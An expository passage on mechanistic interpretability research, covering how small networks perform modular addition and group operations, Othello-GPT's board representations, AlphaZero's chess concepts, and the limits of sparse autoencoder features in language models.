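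Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing all but one circle from each network. The constant-attention network then got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. The ordinary-attention network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. For each of three circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%. So a formula with the wrong middle step can still fit a network's scores fairly well, which is a reason not to rely on goodness of fit alone.

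Zhong and colleagues established that the hidden layer doubles the direction by listing its outputs for every possible input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) went further and asked how it does this. The hidden units replace negative sums with zero. In a simplified version, each unit has its own preferred angle φ and responds to a midpoint at angle x according to max(0, cos(x − φ)). If we weight each unit's response by cos 2φ and add up the results for many units with evenly spread angles, we get approximately this integral over a full turn:

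`∫ max(0, cos(x − φ)) · cos 2φ dφ = (2/3) · cos 2x`

The right-hand side contains the doubled angle. The units in the layer compute it together rather than individually, much as narrow strips add up to an estimate of the area under a curve.

### One procedure or several?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken and colleagues (2025), argues that the variants all follow one more general procedure. The argument starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets people replace one hard remainder problem with several easy ones. Because 12 is 3 × 4, we can find 7 + 8 on the clock from the remainders of 15 when divided by 3 and by 4, which are 0 and 3. The numbers on the clock that leave remainder 0 when divided by 3 are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are 3, 7 and 11. Only 3 is on both lists, so it is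 the answer.

This doesn't work directly when p is prime, such as 59 or 113. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar with looser sets. A hidden unit with frequency k is active for a group of answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Each frequency narrows down the answer differently, and together they identify it.

They also derived how many frequencies a network needs if it picks them at random. To have at least an even chance that the right answer leads every rival by more than a tenth of the maximum score, the number m must satisfy:

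`m > 2 · ln p / (ln(10π) − 1)`

For p = 113, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. This fits well with the three to five that Nanda and colleagues found. Making p ten times larger adds only about two more frequencies. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this slow growth in networks trained with many different values of p, but they couldn't explain why some simpler networks use every available frequency.

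Several of the same researchers then concluded that the pure clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' own clock networks and examined the values entering its hidden units. For the frequency they examined, these values formed a flat disc, as in the pizza network, rather than the circle the clock should have produced. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Across 703 trained networks, those with ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable from those with constant attention.

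This leaves most of the original account in place. Everyone agrees that the network puts numbers on circles, uses a few frequencies, and gives its highest score to the right answer. The dispute is about how it combines the two angles, which Nanda and colleagues attributed partly to multiplication by attention. Their finding that hidden units follow products of waves may be compatible with the later finding, because setting the negative values of a sum of two waves to zero also produces such products.

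Treating clock and pizza as variants of one general procedure makes the account apply to more networks but tells us less about any particular one. For example, the general procedure doesn't explain why 7 + 1 is harder than 7 + 8. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires the more specific account.

### Networks that combine shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a mathematical group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another example is the 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order of the shuffles matters.

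Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the clock to networks trained on such groups. A rotation of the clock face can be written as a small matrix (a grid of numbers), and multiplying two of these matrices combines the rotations. Shuffles also have such matrices, and mathematicians call the basic ones, which can't be split into smaller ones, irreducible representations. They claimed that the networks learn these matrices and multiply them. For modular addition with p = 113, their formula explained 95% to 98% of the variation in the scores. For three networks trained on the rotations and reflections of a 59-sided polygon, it explained 46% to 68%.

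Stander and colleagues studied the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the networks sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as the 24 shuffles that move the top card to third place. If one shuffle moves the top card to third place and the next moves the third card to the bottom, the combined shuffle must belong to the coset of shuffles that move the top card to the bottom. Enough facts of this kind determine exactly which shuffle the combined one is.

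Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that neither account had noticed. The networks contain a small set of vectors that the matrices merely rearrange. For shuffles of four cards, these can be the corners of a tetrahedron. For five cards they can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each hidden unit handles a pair of these vectors, b and b′, and the score for a candidate answer has this form:

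`score = − Σ over pairs of (b · Mb′) × max(0, a · (b − b′))`

Here a is a fixed vector, each dot multiplies two vectors to give a number that measures how well they line up, and M is a matrix that leaves every vector unchanged if the candidate answer is right. The second factor is zero whenever b and b′ are the same vector, so only pairs of different vectors affect the score. If the candidate is right, the vectors in these pairs point away from each other, which raises the score. If it is wrong, M moves some b′ onto b, and the two line up perfectly, which lowers the score.

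The new account uses the matrices from one earlier account and the sorting from the other. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits it with unifying the two. But all three accounts have some support in the networks' weights, so Wu and colleagues needed a way to measure how much each one explains.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

They used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The idea is that someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. A shorter proof of a stronger guarantee indicates a better understanding.

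Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their account of the networks is simple. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and the network then copies whichever number gets the most attention. They wrote 102 strategies for proving a minimum accuracy, which used this account to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off:

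| What the proof uses | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the inside (tries every input) | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's separate paths, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| More of the account of each path | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because the account doesn't match the weights exactly, and a proof has to assume that the small discrepancies combine in the worst possible way. If 100 errors of 0.01 have random signs, their total is typically about 0.1 in size because most of them cancel out, but in the worst case it is 1. Gross and colleagues identified this kind of noise as a main obstacle to short proofs.

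For networks trained on shuffles of five cards, Wu and colleagues turned their account into a proof that runs three times faster than trying every input. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from the accounts of Chughtai, Chan and Nanda or of Stander and colleagues alone. This is good evidence that the new account is more complete, although a better proof might get stronger guarantees from the older ones. For the other 55% of the networks, either the account fits less well or the proof guarantees much less than their actual accuracy, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone.

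*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests accuracy and simplicity together. Of the four tests, it combines prediction with a version of brevity. It doesn't measure intelligibility, since a computer can check a short proof that no person could follow. It is also hard to apply to larger networks. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle is that researchers have had to write the proofs by hand.

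### Mathematical concepts instead of everyday ones

For both the addition network and the shuffling networks, the middle level consists of concepts that people already have, though most people don't use them to do the task. People don't add 7 and 8 by measuring angles, and everyday language has no word for what the addition network's hidden units respond to. But anyone who remembers some trigonometry can work out that network's scores with a pocket calculator. The account of the shuffling networks is harder and requires some university mathematics.

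Having the right concept can make a great difference to what researchers see. One study of networks trained on modular multiplication reported that they used all frequencies, with no obvious pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the order in which the researchers had listed the numbers. With p = 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
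|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 2 by 4 modulo 7, we can write them as powers of 3 and add the exponents, 2 and 4, which gives 6. The powers repeat after six steps, so an exponent of 6 counts as 0, and the answer is 1. This is correct, since 8 is 1 more than 7. Multiplication modulo 7 thus becomes addition modulo 6. The networks' weights look disorderly when the numbers are listed in their usual order, but listing the numbers by exponent shows that the networks use a few frequencies, much like the networks that learned addition.

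Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conjecture that people can understand any procedure that lets a network succeed on new inputs. They cite Nanda and colleagues and Wu and colleagues as evidence that some networks learn genuine algorithms. But these are favourable cases, because mathematicians had worked out the theory of remainders, rotations and groups long before anyone trained a network on them, so researchers already had the concepts they needed. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that even here, mathematics proves only that the procedure for groups gives the right answers. Researchers had to look inside the networks to find out that they use it.

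## Networks that play Othello and chess

Researchers have to choose which terms to use when describing a network's internal states. Mathematical terms worked for the networks that learned modular addition. A network that learned the board game Othello looked complicated when researchers asked which squares were "black" and which were "white", but much simpler when they asked which were "mine" and which were "yours". Chess is harder, because a program that learned the game without human examples may rely on ideas that players have no words for.

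### A network trained on lists of moves

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on a board of 64 squares, starting with four discs in the centre. On each move, a player places a disc on an empty square so that at least one of the opponent's discs is trapped in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A move can flip discs far away, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

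Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, with eight layers and about 25 million weights, on 20 million Othello games. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 and then C4, with letters for rows and numbers for columns. A program had picked every move at random from the legal ones, so the network could learn to play legally but not to play well. Nobody gave it the rules, showed it a board or told it that C4 is next to C5.

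After training, the network's first choice of move was illegal in only 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% before training. Recalling whole games from its training data can't explain this success. The blogger kripken points out that anyone can beat a chess program that only recalls memorised positions, by playing odd moves until it reaches a position it hasn't memorised. Li and colleagues used a similar idea when they trained another copy of the network without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games it had not seen was still only 0.02%.

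Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activation vectors whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which compute only weighted sums, were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. A probe that powerful might compute the board from traces of the moves, but the same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time on an untrained network. Training must therefore have put most of the information in the vectors.

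To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed it. They took a game in progress, chose a square and adjusted the activation vectors by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from white to black. They then worked out which moves would be legal on the altered board and compared them with the same number of the network's top choices. The network made 0.12 errors on average, counting both missing and extra moves, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

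*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the probe result to finding that an onlooker who calls out legal moves has arranged two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches your board. The intervention is like swapping one seed and hearing the calls change accordingly.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The failure of the linear probes was puzzling. Networks consist largely of weighted sums, so later layers can most easily use information that a weighted sum can pick out. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes how he found the reason in a few days' work. One hidden unit seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 when Black was about to move, but to the opposite colours when White was about to move. A single description covers both cases. The unit responds when D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds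 one of the player's own, where the player is whoever moves next. (If C0, the next square on that diagonal, is empty, the player can move there. Nanda numbers the columns from 0.)

The first two moves of a game show how much difference this makes. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, while D5 and E4 are white. Black plays C5, which traps D5. White replies with C4, which traps D4. The new disc on C5 stays black and the one on E4 stays white, but their descriptions relative to the next player change:

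| Position | Next to play | Disc on C5 | Disc on E4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Black's C5 | White | black, "yours" | white, "mine" |
| After White's C4 | Black | black, "mine" | white, "yours" |

Suppose the network stores one number for each disc, 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". The number for C5 goes from −1 to 1, and E4's goes from 1 to −1. Both discs have had both values, so a probe can't identify the black disc from the number alone.

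Giving a linear probe a second input for whose turn it is doesn't help. A disc is white when exactly one of the statements "Black plays next" and "this disc is mine" is true. Networks A and B do the same task in the first section. A linear probe can't do it, but a probe with hidden units can do it as A does. Nanda suspects that the successful probes had learned to do this.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested the idea on Li and colleagues' network. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were right at most 75% of the time, and presumably did that well only because they could still identify the empty squares. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6% of the time.

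Nanda and colleagues also simplified the intervention by adding a fixed vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer, instead of repeatedly adjusting the activation vectors. This changed the network's moves to suit the altered board with an average of 0.10 errors, about as good as the earlier method. Adding a vector for "empty" erased a disc, with 0.02 errors. They also found that some parts of the attention layers drew information only from the next player's earlier moves, and others only from the opponent's.

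Both pairs of words carry the same information, since knowing whose turn it is lets you translate one into the other. But only "mine" and "yours" match the form in which later layers use that information. Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against projecting our preconceptions onto a network. They imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a unit whose value is the square of the distance between them. The unit can be described as representing distance nonlinearly or squared distance linearly. Since the force depends on the squared distance, the second description may be more natural.

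The terms that worked better, a player's discs and the opponent's discs, are familiar to people. They appear in Othello's rules, and players probably think in them. "Black" and "white" describe the board from a spectator's point of view. So when a probe fails, the network may still contain the information in a form that the researchers haven't thought to look for.

### One board or many local rules

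In the account so far, the network works out the board from the moves, then works out the legal moves from the board. This doesn't explain how the network carries out either step. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, think it probably applies many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board.

For the first step, they describe roughly this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule is sometimes wrong about B4 or C4, and later layers correct the mistake. The internal board often changes back and forth between layers, as we would expect if many unreliable rules were adding up.

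For the second step, Lin and colleagues looked for units that recognise patterns, such as an empty square followed by two of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns, and units in three of the later layers identified 75% of them almost perfectly. In most of the later layers, switching off such a unit lowered the probability of the move it supported by an average of 1.5% and barely affected other moves. They also found units that respond mainly to the move number, which could be useful because corner squares are almost never legal moves early in a game.

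Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each hidden unit. Each tree predicts the unit's activation from the answers to a sequence of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. The trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer. The network still played mostly legal moves when Singh and colleagues replaced such units with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the units instead.

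A more specific test gave weaker results. For each square, Singh and colleagues switched off the units whose trees responded to one pattern that makes a move there legal. They then compared positions containing that pattern with positions where a different pattern makes the same move legal. Excluding the middle of the board, where the method worked less well, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the pattern and 0.8% of the others. Such drops were more common where the pattern was present, as expected, but in most positions the network still gave the move a substantial probability, so it must have other ways of finding it.

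If the network does work by thousands of local rules, a middle-level account may need a short description that generates them, since a list that long is hard to call an explanation. One reader commented under Lin and colleagues' report that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also performs a long series of local checks when it runs. We call that program an algorithm because a short piece of code generates all the checks. If the network's rules have a similarly short description, they may also amount to an algorithm, which the network carries out in parallel.

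For the second step, such a description exists, and we can use it to derive the number of patterns. Take a row, column or diagonal with L squares. A pattern begins with an empty square, continues with one or more opposing discs, and ends with one of the player's own. In one direction, the empty square can have up to L − 2 possible end points, and adding up over all starting squares gives (L − 1)(L − 2)/2. Both directions together give (L − 1)(L − 2):

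```
8 rows and 8 columns:  16 · (7·6)                                  = 672
all diagonals:          2 · (7·6 + 2·(6·5 + 5·4 + 4·3 + 3·2 + 2·1)) = 364
total                                                              = 1,036
```

(The total includes patterns that begin on the four centre squares, where nobody ever plays.) We can therefore describe in one sentence what to look for in all the units that recognise patterns, much as one description covered the ten curve detectors in InceptionV1. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes Othello as a test case partly because a move's legality depends on discs across the whole board. Each pattern lies along a single line, though, so a network can handle the whole board by making many local checks.

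Nobody has found an equally short description of how the network computes the board. The network has only eight layers, too few to replay the game move by move, which can take 60 sequential steps. As another reader pointed out, it also can't start from the board it computed for the previous move, because that board becomes available at too late a layer to begin computing the new one. Combining many partly reliable rules in parallel may be close to the best that a network of this design can do. Singh and colleagues add that another researcher, Maar, found circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't follow rules of this kind.

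The "one board" and "many local rules" explanations are partly compatible, because many of the rules take squares of the internal board as input and others update it. The remaining disagreement is over how short a correct account of the first step could be.

### Enough of the board to play legally

Towards the end of a game, the network doesn't always follow the two steps in order. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, all the legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. With few empty squares left, most of them are likely to be legal, so the network may have a shortcut. But it still uses the board, since editing a disc late in the game changed the moves as expected, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99.

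Finding the legal moves in Othello may not require knowing every disc. After Black opens with C5, White can play C4, C6 or E6. Erasing the black disc on C5 would not change these legal moves, so a network that only has to play legally could treat the two boards as the same.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks do this. They trained several kinds of network on Othello games, then gave each one new tasks. For each task, they assigned 0 or 1 at random to every possible board and trained the network further on a small number of examples. If the network relies on the board, two different games that lead to the same board should get the same answer, and games that lead to different boards should often get different answers. Vafa and colleagues scored both on a scale where 1 is perfect:

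| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the new tasks only | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained on Othello first | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Learning Othello first lowered the second score and did not raise the first. For the four other kinds of network, it also lowered the second score but raised the first. All five confused different boards more often when those boards had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the board itself, the output boards often had discs in the wrong state but exactly the right legal moves. The researchers concluded that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves.

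This is good evidence about which new tasks the networks learn easily, but weaker evidence about the procedure they use for Othello, because the extra training changes their weights. The random labels are also an odd task, since a network with a perfect internal board might still give similar boards similar answers and score lower for it. Vafa and colleagues partly answer this objection with three more natural tasks, such as identifying which colour has more discs. Networks that scored better on the random tasks generally did better on these too.

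These results are compatible with probes that read the board almost perfectly, since a network can contain information that it doesn't readily use outside its original task. Calling the internal board a "world model" is therefore an overstatement if the term means that the board should help the network with any question about the game.

The training data also matters. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 140,000 championship games, with a fifth held back for testing, and its top choice of move was illegal 5% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports an earlier finding by Vafa and others that a network of this kind produced mostly invalid games when even a small fraction of its moves were replaced with other legal ones. The network trained on random games did not have this weakness. Cao and colleagues found that this network gave illegal moves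 a combined probability of at most about 7%, with the highest values near the end of the game.

### How good are the two accounts of the Othello network?

The description in terms of "mine" and "yours" takes one sentence, but using it also requires a vector in activation space for each state of each square. With 64 squares, three states and 512 values per vector, that is 98,304 numbers, still far fewer than the 25 million weights. A decision tree with up to four questions in a row can contain 15 different questions, so the 913 trees may contain nearly 14,000, compared with about 935,000 weights in the connections into and out of the units they describe. A person can read any one tree but couldn't keep all of them in mind.

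Prediction is a weak test here, as it was for modular addition, because "it picks a random legal move" already predicts nearly everything the network does. Predicting the rare illegal moves would be a better test. The board alone gives no reason to expect a mistake in one position rather than another, but an account based on rules could identify positions that the rules handle badly. Lin and colleagues proposed checking whether the network's mistakes occur in those positions.

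The board account supports intervention better than any account of InceptionV1 or NETtalk, because a researcher can change the state of a chosen square and predict which moves will become legal. This account is also easy to understand for anyone who knows the game. The rules explain more of how the network works, but interventions on them have been less successful.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

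Li and colleagues knew what to look for because the board fully determines which moves are legal. No one has a complete list of what to look for in a network that plays chess well. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. Its programmers built in the board and the rules but gave it no human games. AlphaZero uses a network to evaluate positions and suggest moves, but it also searches through possible continuations, so even a complete account of the network would explain only part of how it chooses a move.

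McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human chess concepts in the network's activations. They found that the activations predicted many of these concepts accurately, although training had never rewarded the network for playing or working like a person. As kripken notes, the concepts include the values of the pieces and whether a player can capture the queen. Many of the concepts became readable from the activations around the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing fastest.

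This suggests that chess itself makes some concepts useful to any learner. For example, a queen about to be captured matters to anyone who wants to win. But probes alone can't show that the network uses these concepts. McGrath and colleagues end by asking whether people could go beyond human concepts and learn something new from the network.

### Teaching new concepts to four grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting candidate concepts from AlphaZero. They kept only concepts that were new and could be taught to another AI system, which gave some reason to hope that people could learn them too. To test for novelty, they used spectral analysis, which breaks data down into its main components, and removed candidates that merely repeated what human games already contain.

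They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated each remaining concept, without defining the concepts in words. All four became better at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people do not yet have but could learn.

Four players are too small a sample to estimate how many grandmasters, let alone ordinary players, could learn these concepts. Grandmasters also bring decades of practice to each position, so someone who barely knows the rules might learn nothing from the same examples.

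It is harder to tell whether the four players learned AlphaZero's concepts than whether they improved. A grandmaster who studies the positions might learn AlphaZero's concept, learn a different concept that leads to the same moves in those positions, or just become more willing to consider moves that human training discourages. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by testing players on positions where they would lead to different moves.

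The players' lack of a definition matters less. Most English speakers know when to say "the" but can't state the rule, and a chess player may see a good move before working out why it is good. But Boge's standard for having a concept requires more than using it successfully. A grandmaster who met the standard could say which plans the concept helps and which it obstructs, notice when it leads to bad moves, and perhaps teach it to a pupil. Solving the positions is good evidence of a skill and some evidence of a concept in this fuller sense.

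A few positions can serve as a very brief explanation of a concept only because the grandmaster's own knowledge supplies the rest. They could help a player predict AlphaZero's choice in similar positions, though she would have to judge which positions count as similar. How players respond to the positions cannot show that AlphaZero itself uses the concept. Showing that would require intervening on its activations.

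This account does best on intelligibility. Unlike the patterns in photographs that people cannot see, these concepts helped people who studied them play better. But an engineer who wanted to know why AlphaZero chose a certain move would still have no written explanation. She would have to ask a grandmaster, who might recognise that the move was right without being able to explain why.

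## Features found by sparse autoencoders in language models

Nobody has a list of everything a language model might represent, so researchers can't just search its activations for known concepts. Since 2023, many have used sparse autoencoders to derive such a list from the activations, as Gorton did for the missing curve detectors. Researchers disagree about whether the listed features are parts the network actually uses or products of the method.

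### More features than dimensions

A network's features would be easy to list if each hidden unit stood for one thing. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, would explain why units usually don't. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied it in small networks trained on artificial data.

Only two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, but three can share the plane at angles of 120 degrees:

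```
a = (1, 0)
b = (−0.5, 0.87)
c = (−0.5, −0.87)
```

Suppose that the network adds a direction to the activation vector whenever the corresponding feature is on. A later unit can read a feature by multiplying the vector by that feature's direction, number by number, and adding up the results. If only a is on, the readings are 1 for a and −0.5 for each of the others. These unwanted readings are called interference. A unit that replaces negative totals with zero removes them here, but it can't always do so:

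| Features on | Activation vector | Reading for a | Reading for b | Reading for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a and b | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a, and b at half strength | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b and c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row b has disappeared, and in the last row everything has. The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. If each feature is independently on for 1% of inputs, about 1% of the inputs with any feature on have more than one on. If each is on half the time, more than half of those inputs do. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, a network with five features and two dimensions kept only the two most important features when all five were common, but kept more when they were rare.

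Features interfere with each other much less in spaces with more dimensions. Two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 in magnitude, so a language model has room for very many features.

It also complicates the weights. A unit that reads a has a connection of −0.5 to b, even if b is irrelevant to what the unit computes. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections a central issue for reasoning about a model in general, not just about its behaviour on one example.

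### How a sparse autoencoder works

If every activation vector is the sum of a few directions from a long list, it might be possible to work out the list from a large number of vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer that tries to do this. Its hidden layer is much larger than the vectors it receives, with perhaps 16,384 units for vectors of 768 values. The first set of weights, the encoder, works out how strongly each entry in the list is present. The second set, the dictionary, holds one direction per entry and uses them to rebuild the vector:

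```
z    = f(E·x + e)                          strengths of the entries
x̂    = D·z + d                             rebuilt vector
loss = |x − x̂|² + λ·(z1 + z2 + … + zm)
```

Here x is the activation vector, E and D are the two sets of weights, e and d are fixed amounts, and f replaces negative values with zero. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero. The researcher chooses λ, as with the trade-off between accuracy and length in an earlier section. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

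If two features occur together often enough, the penalty leads training to favour a dictionary entry for the pair, even if the network has no such feature. In the example with three directions, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) when a and b are both on. Building it from a and b takes two entries with a strength of 1 each, so the strengths add up to 2. A dictionary with a fourth entry pointing in the same direction as the vector needs only that entry, at a strength of 1.

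A dictionary entry and a feature are therefore different things. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers already use "feature" for both a property of the input and the part of the network that represents it. Calling dictionary entries "features" as well makes it easy to assume that the entries match something the network uses.

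### The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers first applied sparse autoencoders to small language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three autoencoders, with dictionaries of 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on activation vectors from the model's middle layer.

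Many of the features had a recognisable subject. The best-known one responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others responded to errors in code, or to sycophantic or sarcastic praise. Features often responded to the same subject in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. Some responded both to concrete instances of something and to abstract discussions of it.

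Templeton and colleagues also steered the model by holding an entry at a fixed strength regardless of the input. When they set the bridge entry to ten times its normal maximum, Claude mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers and described itself as the bridge. The effect matched the label, which is good evidence that the direction is related to the bridge.

Steering is weaker evidence about what the entry normally does, since the entry never takes such an extreme value in ordinary use. Hu and colleagues point out that different accounts of a part's role can predict the same effect on the output. For example, the entry might help Claude recall facts about the bridge, or mainly make related words more likely. Steering can also succeed without a sparse autoencoder, as when Nanda and colleagues steered the Othello network with directions from simple probes.

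### Who writes the labels?

Nobody could label 34 million entries by hand, so researchers usually have another language model do it:

1. Run a large amount of text through the network and the autoencoder, recording where each entry is active.
2. Collect the passages where the entry is most active, often with some weaker examples.
3. Ask a language model to describe what these passages have in common.
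4. Give a language model the description and some new passages, and ask it which of them activate the entry.

The last step is to score the label. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored labels for autoencoders with 32,768 entries, using equal numbers of active and inactive passages. The average score was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.5. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. A label about adverbs of frequency, such as "often", scored 0.94, while the label "Punctuation marks" scored 0.49.

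A label based mainly on the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones. The curve unit in InceptionV1 that responded most strongly to photographs of clocks would probably have been labelled "clock". Examples can also support several interpretations, as they did with NETtalk's vowels. An entry that is active on passages about cats could stand for cats, for pets or for the word "cat".

Even a perfect label of this kind describes only what makes an entry active, while an explanation must also cover what later layers do with it. Some researchers also list the words that an entry makes more or less likely, but this leaves out effects that pass through other entries first.

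### Larger dictionaries

Researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would list a network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further.

To test completeness, researchers trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries. They then added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. An entry that improved the reconstruction contained information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse repeated information already there, which the combined autoencoder then counted twice.

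Larger dictionaries contain both features that smaller ones lack and finer versions of features that smaller ones already have. In a dictionary of 1,536 entries, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller autoencoder's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29 on text containing such phrases, so it had failed to capture something rather than captured it more coarsely.

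Other entries were finer versions of existing ones. In an earlier study, an entry for text in base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, had split into three, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. This need not be a problem, since an atlas also has maps at different scales. But some entries in the larger dictionaries resembled several entries in the smaller one, as though the autoencoder had combined them. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A dictionary with six entries, for three colours and three shapes, can describe any coloured shape using two entries. A larger dictionary can have nine entries, one for each combination, and then uses only one entry per coloured shape. Such combined entries are a side effect of the penalty described above.

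They looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a dictionary. It had only 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. It split the one for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the labels of the parts, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time.

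However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so "Einstein" may contain something they don't capture. Leask and colleagues studied two fairly small models, and their dictionaries were all smaller than Templeton's. They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

### The same data with a different random start

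A more worrying test keeps the dictionary size fixed. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activation vectors, in the same order, and changed only the random weights they started from. They then paired up the entries of the two to make the matched directions as similar as possible overall. An entry counted as shared if its encoder and dictionary directions both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.)

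The two autoencoders shared only 42% of their entries for Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in any one had no match in the other eight. Many of these entries had poor labels, but some scored very well. One with a score of 0.87 responded to country names abbreviated in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a researcher who trained a different autoencoder might never have found it.

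*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training gave robust results across two random starts. Paulo and Belrose attribute such findings to smaller dictionaries and an older type of autoencoder. They also found more overlap between features from different starts when they used that type.

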